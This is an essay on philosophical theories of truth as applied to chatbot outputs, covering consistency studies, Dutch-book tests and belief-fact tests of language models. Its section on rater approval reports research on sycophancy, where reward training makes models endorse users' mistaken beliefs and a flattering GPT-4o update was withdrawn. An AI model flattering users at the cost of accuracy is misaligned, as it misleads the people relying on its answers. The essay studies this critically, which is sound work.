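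Coherence can mean fluency, fit with a corpus, or logical consistency. An invented biography is fluent and may also be consistent, while a telephone directory is consistent but not fluent. A model that perfectly matched a corpus by authors who disagree would reproduce their contradictions. Ackermann and Emanuilov mostly mean fluency and fit with a corpus. Coherence theorists mean something closer to consistency, but they also require that the statements support one another and that somebody believes them.

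### What prediction rewards

The criticism is sound as an account of what next-token prediction rewards. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus contain the words "The capital of Spain is", and that 70 of them continue with "Seville" and 30 with "Madrid". Suppose also that nothing earlier in the documents helps to predict which word will come. The loss on each document is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gives "Seville" a probability of q and "Madrid" the rest, its average loss is:

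L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of "Seville" | Probability of "Madrid" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 0.7, the share of documents that name Seville. The formula does not take into account which city is actually the capital, and a model that was almost certain of the truth would have the highest loss in the table.

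Real text about Spain overwhelmingly names Madrid as the capital, so a model that matches it will usually give the right answer. But matching a corpus can also make a model inconsistent, even when each author in the corpus is consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for a corpus by two authors who disagree and tend to write in different styles. Suppose one always names Madrid, the other always names Seville, and they write equally often. If 80% of the formal passages come from the first author and 80% of the chatty passages from the second, the best predictor gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.8 after formal text and 0.2 after chatty text. Two users who ask the same question in different styles would get different answers.

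It is rational for a system that predicts what an author wrote to use style as a clue. But, as Dragonevskiy says, a user's choice of style is not evidence about Spain. A larger corpus of the same kind would not help, because the prediction loss does not compare the model's answers across styles. This result applies only to prediction, and developers can reward consistent answers in later training.

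### A guaranteed loss

Philosophers and statisticians have a precise test of whether degrees of confidence are consistent. They treat each probability as the price at which someone will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can combine bets at those prices into a sure profit. Such a combination is called a Dutch book.

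Let p be "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.7 and not-p a probability of 0.5. Someone who buys both bets at these prices pays 1.2. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the buyer gets back 1 and loses 0.2 whatever the facts are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general formula, which adds up the payoff minus the price for each bet:

- If p is true: (1 − 0.7) + (0 − 0.5) = −0.2
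- If p is false: (0 − 0.7) + (1 − 0.5) = −0.2

If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the seller would be certain to lose money instead. Only a total of exactly 1 prevents a sure loss for either side.

The test detects inconsistency without anyone checking an atlas, and for the same reason it would miss a consistent mistake. If p is true, a model that gave p a probability of 0 and not-p a probability of 1 would still pass.

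### How consistent models' answers are

Rewording a question often changes a model's answer even when its overall score hardly changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen 3. They used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, and removed randomness from the models' choice of words. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when they took its most frequent result across wordings, but the verdict of correct or incorrect changed on 16.5% of the questions. Across all the models and tests, up to 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. This may understate the disagreement on the factual questions, because two different wrong answers both count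 as "incorrect". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reported that, on average, 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions drew more than one answer across six wordings.

Negation can also make a language model's answers inconsistent. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions with four reformulations of each, and tested models on them in April 2026. One question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its reformulations is whether it is NOT the case that it is NOT true that they are. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. It scored 98.7% on reformulations in the passive voice and 84.6% on those with double negation. With more reasoning before each answer, its score for all five versions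 rose to 85.4%. The o4-mini model, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning, reached 96.9%. These scores mix consistency with accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer throughout would fail, but they show that the problem is more severe in some models than in others.

In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked models for probabilities in a simulation where the models exchange opinions. They gave a model a claim, its own earlier probability for that claim and the probabilities reported by its neighbors. In a separate request, they replaced the claim with its opposite and subtracted each of those probabilities from 1, so the two answers should add up to 1. Over 2,304 such cases, the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, added up to 1.18 on average, close to the total in the betting example. In a test on 24 artificial situations with exactly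 two possible outcomes, two other small models failed as well. Even so, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly 1 when evidence was provided.

Larger and newer models also fail the betting test, by widely differing amounts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return. They then computed the largest sure profit per unit staked that a bettor could make against each model. The example of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.1 on this measure, because it involves two bets. The average was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91, which fits the idea that coherence is evidence of truth.

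GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished when they asked about all 14 events in one request, and it rose when they added a remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." The model can evidently produce a coherent set of answers, but it doesn't reliably do so when asked one question at a time.

Developers can also train for consistency, with mixed results. Dragonevskiy penalized small models for answers that would give a bettor a sure profit, which cut the profit available from negated claims by a factor of about 100. But a model can be perfectly consistent and still uninformative if it answers 0.5 to everything, and half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers until he added a term that rewarded accurate confidence.

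### Whether the outputs are a system of beliefs

A coherence theorist needs some reason besides coherence to count a model's outputs as a system of beliefs. Coherence theorists replied to Russell that a novelist's coherent story isn't a counterexample because nobody believes it, and a very consistent chatbot might likewise produce coherent text without believing it.

A chatbot's complete set of outputs can't serve as the set of beliefs in a coherence theory. The chatbot will write a story in which Seville is the capital of Spain, and speeches for both sides of a debate about moving the capital. People also say things they don't believe, such as lines in a play, and we leave those out when we work out what they think. To do the same for a chatbot, we would need something other than coherence to decide which outputs express beliefs.

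A language model's direct answers to factual questions are a better candidate for a system of beliefs. Inconsistencies among them don't rule this out, since people also have inconsistent beliefs and give incoherent probabilities. A more serious problem is that it may be unclear what the system contains. If a model endorses a claim in one wording and rejects it in another, or changes its estimate after a remark about coffee, a coherentist doesn't know which answer to include. This problem may never arise for a question like what the capital of Spain is. A coherence theorist should therefore not yet count the outputs as a system of beliefs, but stable answers could become part of one if there were independent evidence that the model believed them. Some researchers look for that evidence in a model's internal activations.

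The chatbot's sentence about Madrid can be true on a coherence theory. Young and Putnam both define truth by what people believe or would believe, and people believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. If the sentence has its ordinary English meaning, it coheres with those beliefs, whatever produced it. By the same standard, a chatbot that consistently answered "Seville" would still be wrong.

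## Pragmatist theories of truth

Pragmatists explain truth through what people do with beliefs, such as testing them, acting on them and defending them to others. They can agree that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true because it fits the facts, but they ask what difference that fit makes to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) distinguishes defining truth (finding a condition that all true claims and no false ones meet) from describing how people use the concept. Pragmatists have often been unclear about which they were doing, and most objections are to pragmatism as a definition of truth.

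### From Peirce to Rorty

C. S. Peirce, an American logician and scientist, began the tradition in 1878 with *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. He thought that the meaning of a concept lies in the effects we expect from whatever it applies to. To call a stone heavy is to say that it will fall if nothing holds it up. Truth's effect, in his view, is that inquiry leads people towards it. Astronomers who measure the speed of light by different methods may get different results at first, but the results converge as the methods improve. Truth, he wrote, is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to come about. Agreement alone does not make an opinion true. Peirce allowed that humans might accept an arbitrary opinion until they died out, but said that a later species of investigators would still arrive at the true one.

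Many sympathetic readers think Peirce was describing what people commit themselves to when they call a belief true, although his wording sounds like a definition. They read him this way because he called the correspondence theory "nominally" correct and objected mainly that it was useless.

William James shifted the emphasis from the end of inquiry to the benefits a belief brings along the way. In his 1907 lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, he imagines being lost and starving in the woods when he finds what looks like a cow path. If he thinks it ends at a house and follows it, he saves himself. The thought is true because it leads him to the house, and James concluded that truth "happens to an idea" when events verify it. He knew that people verify few of their beliefs themselves, and said that beliefs circulate on credit, as banknotes do, provided that somebody has checked them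 directly. Most people who believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain believe it on credit.

James came closer than Peirce to defining truth. In *The Meaning of Truth*, he says that by truth pragmatists mean only the "workableness" of ideas. He had also called the true "the expedient in the way of our thinking", provided it was expedient in the long run and on the whole.

John Dewey thought of inquiry as solving problems, whether in physics, cooking or engine repair. On his account, a true judgment answers a problem the way a key fits a lock. He reserved "true" for the settled results of inquiry, so a hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone has tested it. He later mostly dropped the word "truth", which he had roughly defined this way, and described the goal of inquiry as "warranted assertibility", the standing a claim has when inquiry entitles people to assert it. The logician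 W. V. Quine complained that Dewey was avoiding the subject and choosing to "limp along with warranted belief".

In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam defined truth as what people would be warranted in asserting under ideal conditions. He did not equate it with present justification, because a justified belief can be false. He gave up this definition in the 1990s, partly because he could not explain how anyone would recognize ideal conditions. Doing so from outside all human theories would require the God's-eye view he rejected, and doing so from within a theory would be circular. He came to accept that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs, though he did not extend this to every kind of truth.

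Richard Rorty denied that inquiry needs any aim beyond justification. In 1979 he called truth "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying", a phrase he later admitted was provocative. *Delirium Quantum* (2009) reproduces a similar claim, that inquirers no more need a goal called truth than digestive organs need a goal called health. When he was more careful, Rorty listed the uses of "true" instead of defining it. People use the word to generalize, as in "everything she said is true", to commend, and to caution, as in "that's justified, but it might not be true". The cautionary use is awkward for him because it seems to depend on a difference between being justified and being true. Rorty answered that it expresses only the banal thought that we might be wrong.

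### Useful falsehoods

A false belief can be useful. A hiker who wrongly believes that there are crocodiles in a river may stay out of a current that would have drowned her. There are also useless truths, such as the exact number of pebbles on the riverbed. Russell used cases of both kinds against James in 1910, and argued that calling a belief true does not mean that it furthers our purposes. He added that usefulness is often harder to establish than truth. Anyone can look up whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, but finding out whether believing this benefits people on the whole would take extensive research.

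James could answer that the hiker's belief is not expedient in the long run. Robert Nozick similarly says of false beliefs that "their success is not robust" (quoted in *Against All Likelihood*, 2026). The belief in crocodiles would fail the hiker if she had to cross at a safe spot to get help, whereas a true belief about the current would serve her in both situations.

This explains well why people value true beliefs, but it does not make the definition correct. Engineers have relied on Newton's mechanics for centuries in a huge range of situations, although it is strictly false. And when the robustness reply succeeds, it does so because of what the river is actually like. James accepted that in innumerable cases an idea works only because its object exists, but he insisted that "truth" should still refer to the idea's working and not to the object's existence. But if the existence of the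 house explains why the thought about the cow path works, a correspondence theorist can say that the thought was already true before James set off.

Peirce and Putnam have less trouble with the hiker, since a proper investigation of the river would show that she was wrong. Their theories have difficulty with claims that investigation cannot settle.

### Facts that inquiry cannot reach

Pragmatists also face the question that troubled coherence theorists, of how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. Peirce considered such "buried secrets" and replied that it is unphilosophical to assume that any clear question would remain unanswered if people investigated it for long enough. Not long before he wrote, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

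The stars were a favorable example, because their light was still arriving and scientists only had to learn how to analyze it. If every trace of Austen's day has gone, researchers will have no evidence to study, even after a million years. Peirce's reply is reasonable advice for researchers, who seldom know in advance which questions are hopeless, but it gives no reason to think that every truth has left evidence.

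A pragmatist might say instead that the truth about Austen's sentences is what an observer would have found by counting them that evening. This gives the right answer, but Peirce could not consistently have used it in 1878, because he wrote in the same essay that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is a question of how we arrange the facts, not a question of fact. If so, there is no fact about what the absent observer would have counted. Peirce needed to abandon this remark to give the observer answer, and he later did. Dewey's view has a harsher consequence, since a claim about Austen's output that no inquiry ever settles is neither true nor false.

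### Inquiry that changes the facts

Some truths would stop being true if anyone investigated them thoroughly. "Nobody has entered this tomb since the burial" may be true until the archaeologists go in. Cases like this make trouble for any definition of the form:

p is true if and only if people would accept p if they carried out an ideal inquiry.

Let p be "Nobody ever carries out an ideal inquiry", which is very probably true. The definition implies that it is false:

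1. If people carried out an ideal inquiry, they would know that they had done so, and would accept the opposite of p.
2. By the definition, the opposite of p is therefore true.
3. So somebody, at some time, carries out an ideal inquiry.

The definition implies that an ideal inquiry takes place, and no definition of a word should be able to establish that. The argument does not apply to James and Dewey, because they appeal to tests that people actually carry out. It does apply to Putnam's view of the 1980s, and to Peirce's if he meant to define truth.

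Putnam could reply that the imagined inquirers should judge our situation, not their own, and would then agree that nobody in it carries out an ideal inquiry. But to judge correctly, they would need evidence about how things are when nobody is inquiring. The definition would then give the right answers only because their opinions matched those facts, yet it was supposed to replace the idea that truth is a match with the facts.

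### Truth as a norm

Since about 2000, Cheryl Misak and Huw Price have defended a kind of pragmatism that does not define truth. They ask what conversation would be like without the concept. Suppose Ana says that a museum closes at six and Ben says that it closes at eight. Both are sincere and have good evidence, because Ana read the notice on the door and Ben read the museum's website. If assertion required only sincerity and good evidence, neither would have done anything wrong, and they could leave the matter there. In fact, they would assume that at least one of them was mistaken and try to find out which. Price calls this effect of the concept of truth "convenient friction". Misak adds that asserting something obliges people to give reasons for it and to consider how others could check it.

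None of the three objections applies to this view, because Misak and Price do not say that a claim is true if and only if it is useful or would survive inquiry. Someone who says that Austen wrote ten sentences that day is bound by the norm even though nobody can show that she has broken it. But Misak and Price avoid the objections by explaining what Ana and Ben are committed to without saying what makes one of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that correspondence theorists can accept all of this and add that the museum's actual closing time makes either Ana or Ben right.

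The Madrid sentence is true on nearly all of these accounts, assuming it has its ordinary meaning. Inquiry supports it, travelers can rely on it, and anyone who asserts it can back it up. The chatbot need not have done the inquiry itself. Dewey is a partial exception, because he applied "true" to judgments that conclude an inquiry, and it is doubtful that the chatbot's output is one.

### A consensus theory for language models

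Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that language models call for a different theory of truth, one in the pragmatist tradition. They start from inferentialism, the view that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inference. On this view, understanding "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means knowing that it implies that Madrid is in Spain and rules out Seville being the capital.

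They think inferentialism suits language models for several reasons. Inferentialists such as Robert Brandom treat everyday inferences, like the one from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", as more basic than formal logic, which people derive from them. Models also learn such inferences from examples, without being programmed with logical rules. Inferentialists explain a word like "it" by linking it to earlier words, and a model's layers make similar links. An inferentialist can also discuss what a model's words mean without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

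Their argument about truth has three further steps:

1. Text-only models are connected to the world only through their training text, people's ratings of their answers and their conversations with users.
2. People can alter all of these at will. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably produce the false sentence. So nothing guarantees that the model represents the world, and a correspondence theory does not suit it.
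3. Ratings do give a model's outputs a standard of correctness. Developers use them to reward some answers and discourage others, much as a community sanctions its members for breaking a norm. Truth for a chatbot is therefore what this shared practice establishes.

The second step shows that a model can be misled, but so can a child whose schoolbooks are full of errors, and nobody concludes that the child's sentences need their own theory of truth. The example also counts against the conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa say people can distort the truths that reach a model, which makes sense only if apples have a color that the altered text misstates.

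Inferentialism does not require the conclusion either. Rules of inference might fix what "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means while facts about Spain determine whether it is true. According to *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* (2017), Jürgen Habermas, also cited as a consensus theorist, later accepted that a world independent of human beings constrains what people can say about it.

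### What raters approve

The third step treats raters' approval as if it were a community's agreement about what is correct. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a second network, the reward model. It predicts the choices by giving each answer a score r:

probability that raters prefer answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

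If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the best fit scores A one point higher than B. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

Members of a community that reaches a reasoned agreement exchange arguments and can change their minds. The reward model, by contrast, receives only a rater's choice, which looks the same whether the rater checked an atlas or liked the tone. Raters' approval is also not the end of inquiry in Peirce's sense, since he denied that the opinion of any finite number of people settles what is real. Their approval can still be good evidence because they often know the facts, but it is less reliable when they prefer something else to accuracy.

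Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. The 2026 paper *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

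Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They added signs of a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a model to endorse the mistake in 64 answers and correct it in another 64, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

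They also proved how such a gap affects the chatbot. In an idealized version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and endorsing it scores one point higher than correcting it. Training raises the rate to about 40% if β = 1 and to about 65% if β = 2. If the rate started at 1%, training with β = 1 would raise it to less than 3%, so a model that already rarely endorses mistakes has some protection.

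Shapira and colleagues had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As predicted, choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and more accurate on the others. The experiment tested public reward models, not the raters themselves, and companies may use better reward models. Correction also scored higher than agreement on most prompts.

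Tests that challenge a chatbot and count how often it backs down are harder to interpret, because a model may back down out of uncertainty, as the title of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests. People who are unsure of something also reconsider when others disagree.

These results are a serious problem for a consensus theory based on ratings. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favor agreement with whatever the user believes, on both sides of an issue. Raters could approve "Seville" as the capital of Spain for a user who believes it is Seville, and "Madrid" for a user who believes it is Madrid. If approval made answers true, both answers would be true, even though they contradict each other. Raters may also reward a mistake because they share it, in which case they have a real consensus on something false.

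Arai and Tsugawa could reply that ratings are only part of a wider practice in which other people correct the raters. This theory is better, but it makes the wider practice decide what is true, and the ratings become one fallible attempt to apply its standards. Arai and Tsugawa also consider training in which models rate one another. Two models that shared an error would then approve it in each other, and nobody outside would be there to object.

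### Training on results that a program can check

Suppose developers instead train a model to write code that identifies leap years, and a program tests the code. Code that wrongly calls 1900 a leap year fails the test, however confident the accompanying explanation sounds. Similarly, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. As Shapira and colleagues note, if a reward of this kind favors wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly. But when a reward model trained on human preferences favors wrong answers, it may be reproducing those preferences accurately.

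This is closer to Dewey's picture, in which people correct their ideas by acting on them and comparing the outcome with what they expected. But the model does only part of this. A mechanic who finds that an engine passes every test but still stalls will look for a better test, whereas in this kind of training people usually choose the tests and the model's code only has to pass them. If they leave out 1900, which wasn't a leap year, code that treats every fourth year as one may pass every test and still be wrong. So passing the tests doesn't make the code correct, just as raters' approval doesn't make an answer true.

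The comparison also does not show that models trained on checkable tasks are more truthful on other tasks. Shapira and colleagues mention code tests and proof checkers only as a contrast, and did not study models trained with them. Many questions have no such test. A program can check a chatbot's answer about the capital of Spain only against a list someone compiled, and if the list is wrong, the model will learn the error.

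## Deflationary theories and the concept of truth

Deflationists think truth has no underlying nature of the kind that correspondence theorists, coherentists and many pragmatists try to describe. On their view, someone who says that Madrid is the capital of Spain and then adds that this is true has neither told us more about Madrid nor attributed a deeper property to the claim. Deflationists still have to explain why people have the word "true".

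### Redundancy, disquotation and minimalism

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed the redundancy theory in 1927. He pointed out that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means only that Caesar was murdered, and "It is false that Caesar was murdered" means that he was not. A. J. Ayer concluded that "true" does not stand for anything. Peter Strawson agreed that the word adds nothing to what a speaker states, but pointed out that people do things with it, such as confirming or conceding a colleague's point by saying "That's true."

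W. V. O. Quine applied "true" to sentences because he did not believe in propositions. Quotation marks turn a sentence into a name for itself, and "is true" cancels them. "'Snow is white' is true" is therefore about snow, though it looks like a remark about words. Quine wrote that "by calling the sentence true, we call snow white" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers call this view disquotationalism.

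Paul Horwich's minimalism is the mildest of the three. He accepts that truth is a property of propositions but denies that it has any underlying nature. His theory consists of the instances of the equivalence schema, one for each proposition (apart from those that lead to paradox), and he thinks that nothing deeper explains them. Madrid is the capital of Spain because of the country's political history, and the earth goes round the sun because of gravity. No common explanation covers both, whereas shared ancestry explains why all mammals are mammals. Anil Gupta objects that a theory with an axiom for every proposition has to use every concept there is to explain the single concept of truth. Horwich accepts that his list of axioms is infinite and argues that no short definition can replace it.

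For a deflationist, to call the chatbot's sentence true is just to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It doesn't matter how the network produced the sentence, as long as the sentence has its ordinary English meaning.

### "Everything the witness said is true"

It is easy to drop the word from "It is true that Caesar was murdered". It is much harder to drop it from "Everything the witness said is true". Suppose a juror trusts a witness but has forgotten most of the testimony. Without the word "true", she would have to express her trust with a list:

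If the witness said that the car was red, the car was red; if the witness said that the light was green, the light was green; and so on.

The list needs an entry for everything the witness might have said, so no one could finish it. A logician could write "For all p, if the witness said that p, then p", but ordinary English has no word that can replace the last p. "Whatever it was, if the witness said it, then it" is not a sentence, because "it" takes the place of a noun and "then" must be followed by a whole clause.

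The equivalence schema solves the problem. "The car was red" is equivalent to "The proposition that the car was red is true", so the juror can put the second in place of the first, and do the same for every other entry. Each entry now ends with a noun phrase followed by "is true", and she can generalize over the noun phrases:

For every proposition x, if the witness said x, then x is true.

She has committed herself to the color of the car and the state of the light without remembering either. Similarly, a voter can say "Something the minister said is not true" without knowing which of his claims is wrong. Most deflationists think people have a concept of truth because it lets them endorse or reject claims they cannot state. So "true" can be indispensable in practice even if truth has no hidden nature.

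### Explaining success

Hilary Putnam objected that truth helps to explain why people succeed. Suppose a visitor wants to watch a debate in the Spanish parliament, believes that it meets in Madrid, and takes a train there. It seems that she gets what she wants because her belief is true. A deflationist can explain her success without mentioning truth, by saying that she believes that the parliament meets in Madrid and it does meet in Madrid. On this view, the general claim that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want is another endless list, with an entry for each possible belief, and the word "true" lets us state it in one sentence.

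Nic Damnjanovic questions this reply. The generalization that metal objects conduct electricity is enough to make being metal an explanatory property, and he asks why "People with true beliefs tend to succeed" should not do the same for truth. Deflationists can answer that metals conduct electricity for a shared reason, while the visitor's success depends on facts about trains and a cook's on facts about ovens.

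Philip Kitcher's example of a map is harder for deflationists to explain. A good map gets its owner to hundreds of places. A list that pairs each arrival with the correct markings that led to it accounts for every trip, but it leaves out that all the trips succeeded because the map was accurate. A deflationist can reasonably add that surveyors drew the markings to fit the ground, but this describes how a representation comes to match what it represents, which is the kind of thing correspondence theorists wanted to explain. If similar explanations worked for beliefs and sentences, it would be harder to maintain that truth has no nature.

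### A standard beyond justification

Truth also seems to be a standard that people hold one another to. If Ana says that the museum closes at six when it actually closes at eight, others can correct her, however good her evidence was. Crispin Wright argued in 1992 that deflationists' own schema commits them to this standard, but that they cannot accommodate it.

Wright argued that "true" and "justified" behave differently when combined with "not". Nobody has good grounds for saying that Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807, but it doesn't follow that anyone has good grounds for saying that she did not. If it is not true that she wrote ten, however, then by the schema she did not write ten, and so it is true that she did not. Wright concluded that "true" marks a standard for assertion separate from justification, and that a word which does this must attribute a real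 property.

Hartry Field and Horwich accept the separate standard but reject the last step of Wright's argument. Ana should not say that the museum closes at six unless it closes at six, and this rule can be stated without mentioning truth. There is a similar rule for every other claim, and the word "true" lets people state all these rules at once. This is a good answer to Wright, but it doesn't explain why people care about following such rules.

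Wright and Michael Lynch prefer pluralism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lynch holds that "true" names a role defined by familiar principles about objectivity and inquiry. Correspondence might fill the role for claims about material objects, and some kind of assertibility might fill it for moral claims, much as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. This helps explain how arguments that mix moral claims with claims about events can be valid. If each premise has a property that fills the role, so does the conclusion, even if the property differs between premises. A deflationist may reply that if truths share only a few familiar principles, they have very little in common.

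### The minimalist condition

If truth has no hidden nature, having the concept of truth cannot require knowing about one. On a minimalist account, a person has the concept if she is disposed to accept instances of the equivalence schema, and so can use "true" to endorse what others say and to generalize about it.

Researchers could test whether a language model behaves this way by writing thirty statements by a witness to an invented burglary and telling the model that everything the witness said is true. The model should then answer questions about the burglary as it would if they had given it the statements as plain facts. If the witness said the window was open and the researchers later add that it was shut, the model should stop accepting that everything the witness said is true. The model could not pass by recalling an answer from its training data, because the burglary is invented.

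If the model produced "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", that would be much weaker evidence, because the example appears throughout the literature on truth. A chatbot that opens its replies with "That's true" whatever the user has claimed is also only imitating endorsement.

A model might pass the burglary test in most wordings and fail in a few, perhaps because of double negations like those Gu and Chen used. People also make mistakes with them, so occasional failures of this kind don't show that a speaker lacks the concept of truth.

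A more serious difficulty is that a program of a few lines could add "is true" to the end of any sentence and remove it again. Nobody would say this program has the concept of truth, because it doesn't accept anything. The minimalist condition requires someone to accept the instances, which means believing them or something close to it. A model's behavior on the burglary test would therefore meet the condition only if its answers expressed something like acceptance.

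### Dummett on winning at chess

Michael Dummett argued in 1959 that the schema leaves out the point of having a concept of truth. Suppose someone has learned which chess positions count as wins, but nobody has told her that players try to win. She can classify every position correctly and still not know what winning is. Dummett thought that someone who knows only the conditions under which each sentence is true similarly doesn't know what truth is, because she also has to know that people who make assertions aim at truth.

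He meant that an assertion presents something as true, so a false assertion is open to criticism whatever the speaker wanted. He did not mean that everyone tries to speak truly, just as not every chess player tries to win. Liars depend on their listeners assuming that they are following the usual practice.

A minimalist can reply that the woman does know what checkmate is, since the rules define it by the position of the pieces. Players also want to checkmate their opponents, but that is a separate fact about them. Likewise, people want to know when the museum closes and where the parliament meets, and we can describe these wants without using the word "true". The dispute therefore depends on whether the concept of truth is more like that of checkmate or that of winning. Dummett's comparison seems right about assertion, because someone who didn't know that assertions are supposed to be true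 would badly misunderstand what people do when they talk, though it is less clear that she would misunderstand the word "true".

To meet Dummett's condition, a chatbot would have to treat the falsity of a sentence as a reason against giving it as an answer. For example, it might run a search without being asked when its evidence is poor, and drop its first answer if the search contradicts it. It should drop the mistaken answer even when the user would have preferred it. A model that only follows raters' preferences might behave well on questions where raters reward accuracy and badly on those where they reward agreement, so a test of the condition has to include both kinds.

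Writing "One should say only what is true" would not show that a chatbot follows that rule, because a person can recite the aim of chess without playing it. Apologizing for a mistake whenever a user objects would not show it either, if the chatbot also apologizes for correct answers. The same distinction between stating a rule and following it arises in work on Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assertion and Belief* that models have learned a fact about sentences and not a requirement on speakers.

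### Davidson on belief and error

Donald Davidson thought that a creature needs the concept of truth before it can believe anything at all. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp that a belief can be false, and so must grasp the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be.
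3. It can grasp this difference only by communicating with others, who may disagree with it about a world they share.

To support the first step, Davidson asked what happens when a man believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty. The man is surprised, and Davidson thought surprise requires more than replacing one belief with another, because the man has to notice that his earlier belief was false.

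Many philosophers reject the first step of Davidson's argument. A dog that runs to its bowl, finds it empty and goes to look in the kitchen seems to have believed that there was food in the bowl and then changed its mind, and it doesn't seem to need thoughts about its own beliefs to do this. Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs, an implausible position that weakens his argument. Even so, he described an ability that adult humans have and that simple correction does not require.

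Suppose a chatbot has planned a day in Madrid around a museum it listed as open on Mondays, and a search then shows that the museum is closed. If it only replaces the museum with another, it resembles the dog. To do what Davidson had in mind, it would have to treat its earlier answer as a mistake. It would reconsider the restaurant it chose for being near the museum, and check other opening times it took from the same unreliable page. A notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes would not count as grasping error, since the company put it there. A trained habit of adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, however well supported, would only imitate that grasp.

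### Whether models tell belief from fact

Anyone who grasps that beliefs can be false can distinguish what a person believes from what is so. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true.

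The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives average results for newer models, which it defines as GPT-4o and those released after it in May 2024, and for older ones:

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
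| Drop in acknowledging "I believe that…" when the belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop in acknowledging "Mary believes that…" when the belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains. If he then asks what fraction he believes they use, the model replies that the 10% figure is a myth. He adds that reasoning models have the same kind of trouble.

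A model that could not tell belief from fact should also fail when the false belief is Mary's rather than the user's, but the newer models rarely do. They seem to be able to make the distinction but not to apply it when the user is mistaken.

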